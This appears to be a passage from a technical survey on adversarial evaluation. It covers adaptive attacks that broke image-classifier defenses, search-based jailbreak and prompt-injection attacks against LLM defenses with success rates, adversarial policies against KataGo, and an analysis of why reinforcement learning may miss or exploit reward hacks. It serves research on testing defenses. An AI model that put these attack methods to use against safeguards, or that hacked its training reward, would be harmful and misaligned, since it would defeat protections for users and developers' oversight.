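For each test image, they draw random altered versions, some well inside the limit and some exactly at its edge. They then replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the original image belongs to one class and every altered version drawn at the edge belongs to the other, so adversarial examples exist by construction. They then run the attack from the original evaluation on this modified network. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example at least 95% of the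 time.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses. Earlier attacks had already broken eleven of these, and the team broke the other two. Eleven of the 13 original evaluations failed the test. In one of them, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. After the team fixed the error and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the attack got a perfect score on the test. The same attack lowered the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

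Two faulty evaluations passed the test, each because of a different gap in the method. In the first, the attack worked correctly, but the evaluation gave it the model's own guess as the true label. When that guess was wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not detect this error because the guess and the true label always agree in the planted problem. In the second, the planted examples were too easy to find. Random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing was weak evidence that the attack worked well. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with random guessing and advise starting with the hardest version of the test.

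An attack that finds a planted weakness may still miss a natural one, since natural adversarial examples can be harder to reach than those near the limit. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a trustworthy evaluation, but not sufficient. The test does show whether the search can find a failure in a very similar model when one is certainly there, which the five signs can't show.

*Auto-ART* lists gradient masking as a problem still under development, with no single method that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. Gradient masking also occurs outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Their designers altered the gradients that these attacks rely on but kept testing with fixed attack settings. Some of the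 defenses seemed to offer privacy without the usual loss of adversarial robustness, but they followed the usual tradeoff much more closely when tested with attacks adapted to them.

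## Adaptive attacks and the defenses that fell after the lesson was known

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it will test. In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defense tested it this way. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better testing had led to better defenses. They picked thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and found a much stronger attack on every one. Most of the defenses added no robustness, although most of the designers had run adaptive attacks of their own.

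The stronger attacks used gradient descent, BPDA and EOT, which were already well known. But designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering whether it suited the new one. In other cases they gave the search the wrong objective or stopped it too early.

### A detector tested with overconfident images

"The Odds are Odd", published in 2019, is a detector that adds random noise to an image and looks at how the classifier's scores change. The idea is that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary photos. Call the winning label's score minus another label's score the lead. The detector calculates how much the lead shrinks, on average, under noise $\delta$:

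$$\text{shrinkage}(x) = \text{lead}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\text{lead}(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the shrinkage is above a threshold, the detector rejects the image. The example below uses invented numbers and a threshold of 3.

| Image that the classifier labels "toaster" | Lead | Lead under noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a toaster | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Dog, altered by PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
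| Dog, altered as little as possible | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |
| Dog, altered by PGD with EOT | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Dog, altered to have a toaster's scores | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The designers' best test used PGD with EOT, as in the fourth row. EOT made the wrong label hold up better under noise, but PGD maximized that label's lead, and an abnormally large lead still shrinks noticeably when noise is added. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images.

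An attacker doesn't need a high lead, only one that looks normal. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose an ordinary photo $x_t$ from another class and searched for an alteration $x'$ of the dog with nearly the same scores:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2$$

Here $z$ is the list of scores for all labels. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the attackers also averaged the new objective over random noise, the detector caught none. Both teams had used EOT, but only one had applied it to a suitable objective.

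### An attack that raised the wrong score

Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense has one detector for each class, trained to accept images of that class and reject altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the defense rejects the image if that label's detector gives it a low score.

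Suppose an attacker has altered a photo of a dog so that the classifier says "cat". The attacker now has to get past the cat detector. At this point the designers' attack maximized

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

where $h_i$ is the score from detector $i$ and $y$ is the true label, "dog". This is the highest score from any detector except the dog's. If the cat detector gives −2, the horse detector gives 1, and the defense accepts scores above 0, the attack can raise the horse score from 1 to 3 and achieve nothing. The defense still rejects the image because the cat score is still −2.

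Another version has no separate classifier and picks the label whose detector gives the highest score. The designers attacked it with the same formula. If the dog detector gives 5 and the cat detector gives 1, adding 4 to both scores raises the attack's objective from 1 to 5, but the label is still "dog".

Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong label $t$ at a time. Against the version without a classifier, they maximized

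$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

until label $t$ was clearly winning, and then maximized $h_t$ alone to avoid rejection. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. For the version with a classifier, they used the classifier's scores to get the wrong label and then raised the matching detector's score, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more point, so some robustness was probably real. But 37% was still less than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

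They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The designers' loss was not consistent, so even a perfect optimizer could have maximized it without fooling the defense. Repairing the gradient would not have helped here, unlike with obfuscated gradients, where the loss is suitable but the attack has no useful gradient to follow.

### Searches that stopped too soon

Some tests needed little more than extra computation. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong labels, in the hope that one altered image will not fool them all. Its reported accuracy was 48%, for changes of up to about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one step at a time:

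| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps of PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

The original paper listed many attacks, which made the evidence look strong. But three of them were close variants of PGD with the same ten steps, so if one failed the others probably would too. A different kind of attack finished breaking the defense. It starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the model and moves back towards the original image.

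k-Winners-Take-All masks its gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch which outputs survive and make the loss jump. Its designers knew about black-box attacks and added one, which created images to fool an independently trained copy of the network. Such images often fail to fool the original. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random shifts. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% on a model that combined the defense with adversarial training. The defense had made adversarial training much worse, as thermometer encoding had.

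*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) broke four more detectors the following year. To fool a classifier and a detector together, attackers usually minimize a weighted sum of two losses, $\ell_f + \lambda \ell_g$. This can use most of the permitted change to make an image look extremely harmless to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste".

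Their attack works on one goal at a time. If the image does not yet fool the classifier, the next step works on that, and otherwise it works on the detector. They also remove the part of each step that would affect the other goal. For a step on the classifier, the direction is

$$\nabla \ell_f - \frac{\nabla \ell_f \cdot \nabla \ell_g}{\|\nabla \ell_g\|^2}\, \nabla \ell_g$$

If the classifier's gradient is (3, 1) and the detector's is (0, 1), the step uses (3, 0), which to a first approximation does not change the detector's score. The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0%, and all four detectors did worse than random guessing. One of them, the Honeypot defense, plants easily found patterns in the network to lure attackers. Its designers had measured an attack success rate of 2%, and the new attack reached 100%.

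### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers who turned to language models mostly went back to weaker tests. Many tested their defenses on a fixed list of known attacks, or ran a general-purpose search for attacks with a small budget. The defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user.

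Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve such defenses with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks exceeded 90% against most of the defenses. Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and using them to make new proposals. There were four kinds of search:

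- Gradient methods estimate which word changes would help and then convert the result back into real words.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. It made five attempts in each session, saw the target's reply and a score after each one, and was updated with GRPO.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising texts and asks a language model to write variations on them, with up to 800 queries per case.
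- Human participants write and revise attacks by hand. The competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods for text as "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three. An attacker can change a colour value slightly but has to replace a word with another word, and even a slight rewording can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient method on only one defense, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Gradient methods can also require many queries. One widely used method makes 256,000 (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize a suffix of about 20 word fragments. A failed gradient attack on a language model is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when nobody has tried to mask the gradients.

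The evolutionary search also needed a graded score. If each attempt is marked only "success" or "failure", near misses score the same as every other failure, and until an attempt succeeds the search is little better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

The table shows the success rates of prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

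| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
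| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0% against every defense and also with no defense. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, so a zero on the fixed test gave almost no information about which system was safer. Some defenses helped. PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognize injected instructions, held the search to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%, and part of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much. A version with an acceptable rate of false alarms might stop fewer attacks.

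Knowing the defense's design helped the attacker. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

The human participants did better still. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search had tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

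How strong a defense looks also depends on the measure. In one scenario, 11.1% of all submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. MELON was a strong defense against single attempts, but an attacker who can try several hundred times needs only one success.

In tests of StruQ, a defense that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to hack its own reward by repeating a string many times, which raised its score without showing any real weakness in the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. An automatic score can therefore make a defense look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

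### KataGo and the opponents it never met

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. This training might remove its weaknesses, since each copy benefits from the other's mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it had by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

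Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary by having it play against KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. They then blocked that trick and trained again.

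The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72% of games. Amateurs can easily beat this adversary because it learned to exploit one weakness rather than to play Go well.

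Of these cases, this is the closest to the question about reward hacking, because the search that missed the flaw was a very large but ordinary training run. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove exploits that are easy to discover. A human expert could easily copy the ring once someone had found it, but self-play had given KataGo little incentive to explore it.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The hardened program no longer lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against it. They also tested two other defenses. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training a defender for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network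 from KataGo's.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries used some variation of the ring. The variations look alike to a person, and the same response works against them all, but the programs had not learned a general rule. The 91% result came from a new attack that got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Training that adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

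The hardening had some effect. The new adversary trained against the nine-round defender almost stopped winning when that defender examined more positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed adversary took little computation, while finding new adversaries took 18 times as much as the defender's training over the nine rounds. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, but none of the programs they tested was robust.

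### How to test a defense

Each of these defenses did well against the attacks its designers had in mind but failed against one built later. Tramèr and colleagues express this as an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Surviving a known attack is therefore only a basic check, even if that attack was adapted to another defense. The final test needs a new search for attacks after the defense is finished.

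Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping adaptive attacks simple, because when a simple attack fails, a researcher can usually find out why and fix it. One detector's designers had tested it with an attack that combined four losses, and it was hard to tell which of them the attack was improving. Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector by making a strongly misleading image and then moving it gradually back towards the original until it passed both of the detector's checks.

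Comparing an adaptive attack with one that ignores the defense also helps show whether the adaptive attack is weak. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images at random before classifying it. Its reported accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack, which averaged the results of several failed attacks. Such a small difference suggested that the adaptive attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the search, and accuracy dropped to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the model achieved without the defense.

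Running the defended model repeatedly on unaltered images can also expose problems. One defense used so much randomness that it mislabelled the same ordinary image 5–10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the image until the model mislabelled it.

No attack can prove a defense secure, so Nasr and colleagues say that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break the defense and, if they fail, report that.

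### Image robustness now

Designers no longer have to choose every attack themselves, because they can use AutoAttack, a standard suite from 2020. It combines four attacks: two forms of PGD, a search for the smallest change that fools the model, and a random search that needs no gradients. Designers don't have to choose any settings. According to *Auto-ART*, tests of more than 50 published defenses with AutoAttack found that the reported accuracy of most was more than 10 percentage points too high. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models.

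A standard suite such as AutoAttack can't replace adaptive attacks. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defenses that detect and reject inputs. RobustBench therefore excludes models that behave randomly or run an optimization loop on each input, and it invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

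*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from this leaderboard, published up to 2024. Nearly all the progress has come from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best model classified 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The best defense in the 2018 case study reached 47% at the same limit. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at this limit averaged 53%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4, the average was 47%.

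Robustness still reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6% of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without that training. Some of that difference comes from network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

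These scores apply only to the kind of change the test allows. *Auto-ART* describes another benchmark, which ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. Accuracy based on each model's worst result was lower than random guessing would give.

Mathematical proofs avoid the problem of weak attacks, and RobustBench makes an exception to its rules for defenses that have one. Its example is randomized smoothing, by Cohen and colleagues (2019). This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no alteration shorter than

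$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.64. Changing every colour value in a typical ImageNet picture by 4 on the 0–255 scale gives a length of about 6.1, nearly ten times as far. The guarantee holds against every possible attack, but covers only a small part of what the usual tests allow.

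Similarly, some language-model assistants decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted text, so injected instructions cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, these systems can't handle tasks where the next action depends on what they read.

Most deployed systems have no such protection. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models that interpret images, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or miss prohibited content, techniques more than a decade old succeeded 22% to 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used simple attacks, so these figures are lower bounds.

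## Why ordinary reinforcement learning may miss a flaw in its reward

A training run searches possible policies, guided by the proxy reward. If the scorer has a flaw and the run ends without exploiting it, the KL penalty or some other limit may have outweighed the extra reward from exploiting it, or the run may never have found the flaw.

An image attack can fail in the same two ways. If it takes a change of at least 12 on the 0–255 scale to get the dog classified as a "toaster", an attack limited to 8 correctly finds nothing. If a change of 6 would be enough and PGD misses it, the attack is weak. A reinforcement learning run is comparable to a weak attack only if it misses a hack within its budget.

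### Hacks that the budget excludes

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. Moving a little probability towards a response $y$ gains its reward $r(x,y)$ but costs roughly $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. At the best policy this balance is the same for every response, since otherwise moving some probability would still help. It follows that

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

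Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, start from this formula, which earlier work had derived.

Suppose the starting policy writes a certain hack once in a million responses, and the scorer gives it 1 point more than every other response. The penalty allows the hack's odds to grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, which brings the hack to about 2.2% of responses. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 485 million, which brings the hack to about 99.8%.

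| KL coefficient β | Share of responses that hack, at the optimum | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The switch happens around $\beta = 1/\ln(10^6) \approx 0.072$, where the hack is as likely as all other responses combined. A developer who trained to the optimum at $\beta = 0.2$ would find one hack in about 6,700 responses. That rate is correct for $\beta = 0.2$, but it gives little warning of the much higher rate at $\beta = 0.05$.

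A KL budget is also looser than a pixel limit in one respect, because it limits an average over responses, while a pixel limit applies to every image. A policy that uses the one-in-a-million hack 1% of the time has a divergence of only 0.08, so a tight budget can rule out constant hacking but still allow occasional hacking.

*DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. With penalties this small, the budget often doesn't prevent the hack. At either value, the formula predicts the hack in more than 99.99% of responses, although GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its coefficient isn't quite on the same scale. If such a run shows no hacking of this kind, the more likely explanation is that it never got near the optimum.

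### Hacks that the search never meets

A policy learns from the responses it writes. Take a run with 64 prompts per step, 8 samples per prompt and 200 steps:

$$64 \times 8 \times 200 = 102{,}400 \text{ responses}$$

The one-in-a-million hack should appear 0.1 times in that many responses, and the chance that it never appears is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{102{,}400} \approx e^{-0.1024} \approx 0.90$$

So about nine runs in ten never produce the hack. At $\beta = 0.05$ the best policy for this objective would hack almost every time, yet most developers who trained on it would record a hacking rate of zero. This case corresponds to a weak attack. A developer would need about 3 million responses, or 29 runs of this size, for a 95% chance of seeing the hack even once.

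The calculation assumes that the probability of the hack stays at one in a million throughout training. In a real run it drifts, because reinforcing one response also changes the probability of related ones. The hack could become more common or rarer before anyone has seen it.

Until the hack appears, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The adjusted score, or advantage, of response $i$ in a group is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

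where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If all the rewards equal some number $c$, then $\bar r = c$ and every numerator is zero. So is $\sigma$, and implementations set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) spells out the consequence. Since the advantage multiplies every term in the reward part of the objective, that part has no gradient, and only the KL penalty is left. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the name "zero-variance prompts" for prompts whose groups end up this way.

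For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how the signal depends on the number of successes. If $k$ of the $G$ responses succeed, the update equals the contrast between successes and failures multiplied by

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight responses, this factor is 0.5 if four succeed, 0.33 if one does, and zero if none or all do. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups where the factor is zero and generates new ones until the batch is full, so that every group in the batch gives a signal.

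Ordinary responses usually differ in reward, so most real groups produce an update. But the update depends only on how the responses in the group compare, so a hack that appears in none of them does not affect it.

Training may also fail to reinforce a hack that does appear, if the hack earns the same reward as honest work. When six programs in a group of eight pass the tests honestly and two pass by cheating, all eight get the same reward and so have an advantage of zero. Hacking should therefore spread faster where honest success is rare, and *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that it does. The experiment limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made hacking take over sooner in both models tested. Easier problems had the opposite effect on one of the two, Phi-4-mini, which kept solving them honestly. A model that rarely hacks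 on easy tasks may therefore hack more often on hard ones.

### How far this resembles a vanishing gradient

The rounding defense had an adversarial example close by and a slope of zero. Training has something similar, even without any sampling. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable score $z_y$ per response, the slope of the expected reward $V$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

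For the hack, this slope is one in a million times 1 point. An infinitely large batch would measure the slope exactly, but it would still be tiny.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for language models in general. For each prompt $x$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \text{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

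where $L$ is the maximum length of a response, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. If nearly all the likely responses score the same, the gradient nearly vanishes, however much better some unlikely response would score. In three of the seven datasets they examined, many prompts were in this state while their average reward was still poor, and reinforcement learning barely improved those prompts.

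Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, applied the same reasoning to scoring errors. Suppose the proxy and the true reward disagree only on a set of responses $\mathcal{Z}$, by at most $\Delta$. Training on either reward for a time $T$ then gives almost the same policy, within a distance $\epsilon$, provided that

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

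where $B$ bounds the size of the features that describe each response. They call such errors benign. For the policy that comes out of that run, they are. But the condition tightens very fast as training gets longer. With $B = \Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee covers errors with a starting probability of up to about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ at $T = 1$, and only $4 \times 10^{-11}$ at $T = 2$. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple linear policy, so these numbers don't carry over to real runs. The dependence on training time is the useful part, because an error that is harmless in a short run has no such guarantee in a longer one.

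The problem resembles masked gradients but has a different cause. Rounding breaks the gradient between the image and the loss, whereas in training the policy's gradient can be close to zero even when the reward model's gradients are intact. A reward model is usually an ordinary neural network, so someone with its weights can still follow its gradients towards high-scoring text. Researchers have run targeted searches of this kind against reward models that policies had barely hacked during training.

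The flatness also depends on the policy and the reward model together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal rewards to another's, leaving the second with almost no gradient to follow. As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, even with a KL penalty in the objective. A developer who swaps in a new starting model therefore changes the search, even if the reward model and every setting stay the same.

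In a real GRPO run, moreover, the signal is absent for most of the run and then arrives all at once, rather than fading smoothly. If one response in a group of $G$ scores higher than the rest, which all tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare success. Sampling the response once may still not be enough to make it common, since a one-in-a-million response can become much more likely and still be very rare.

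Changing the starting policy is a more dependable way to strengthen the search. In the 2023 experiments, reinforcement learning after supervised training on as few as 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Supervised training can also make hacks easier for reinforcement learning to find. *Countdown-Code* (2026) mixed hacked solutions into the supervised training data of three small models, and hacking began earlier in reinforcement learning when the data contained more hacks.

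### Over-optimization and best-of-n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) provided the early measurements of over-optimization. Its gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The policies were GPT-3 models, which are now old, but researchers still use the paper's fitted curves.

They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training: the starting policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For the distance this moves the output from the starting policy, they used a formula that was standard at the time:

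$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value they tried. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The $\alpha$ term describes the early improvement and the $\beta$ term describes the loss that eventually outweighs it, so gold reward rises and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

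They found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. The penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not how much gold reward it had at a given distance. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They therefore advised against using KL to compare different methods, and pointed out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget.

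The one-in-a-million hack shows how much the hacking rate can depend on whether optimization is aimed at the hack. Best-of-1,000 picks the hack only if it appears among the thousand responses, which happens 0.1% of the time. A different policy with the same KL divergence of 5.9 could produce the hack in 48% of its responses. A developer who found best-of-1,000 to be safe would therefore have learned very little about the second policy.

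Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers and the scorer prefers one, best-of-n can never move the model further than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the model would hardly ever write it twice, or more precisely when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form answers often meet that condition, but short or predictable answers don't.

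*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model, so over-optimization doesn't require one. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating too far. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might break down for models that could.

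### Hacks that no budget excludes

The hack in the worked example was worth 1 point, and a strong enough KL penalty kept it rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether some rewards contain hacks that no KL penalty can keep out. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the scorer's error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare under the starting policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

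$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is short. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of responses that score above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and it costs roughly

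$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(X > t)}$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and take $c = 1$. With $t = 100$, the policy produces such scores 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, which raises the average score by about 2 points at a KL divergence of 0.036. With $t = 10{,}000$, it produces them once in 10,000 responses and gains the same 2 points, but the divergence is only 0.0008. Rarer and more extreme hacks therefore achieve the same gain with less divergence. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which has a light tail, a 2-point gain requires a divergence of at least 2.

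If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, such a policy can score extremely well while being no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They also proved that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and think its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall.

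The heavy-tail theorem shows that ruinous policies exist with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that a training run will find one. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

The researchers then measured the tails of two open reward models. For the main test, they had the chat model Llama 2 write 16,000 texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked light-tailed on the smaller model but were ambiguous on Starling. Since sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, they also ran 1,000 rounds of an adversarial search called accelerated coordinate gradient, which uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33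 for ordinary text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas the heavy-tail theorem needs large gains at a small KL divergence.

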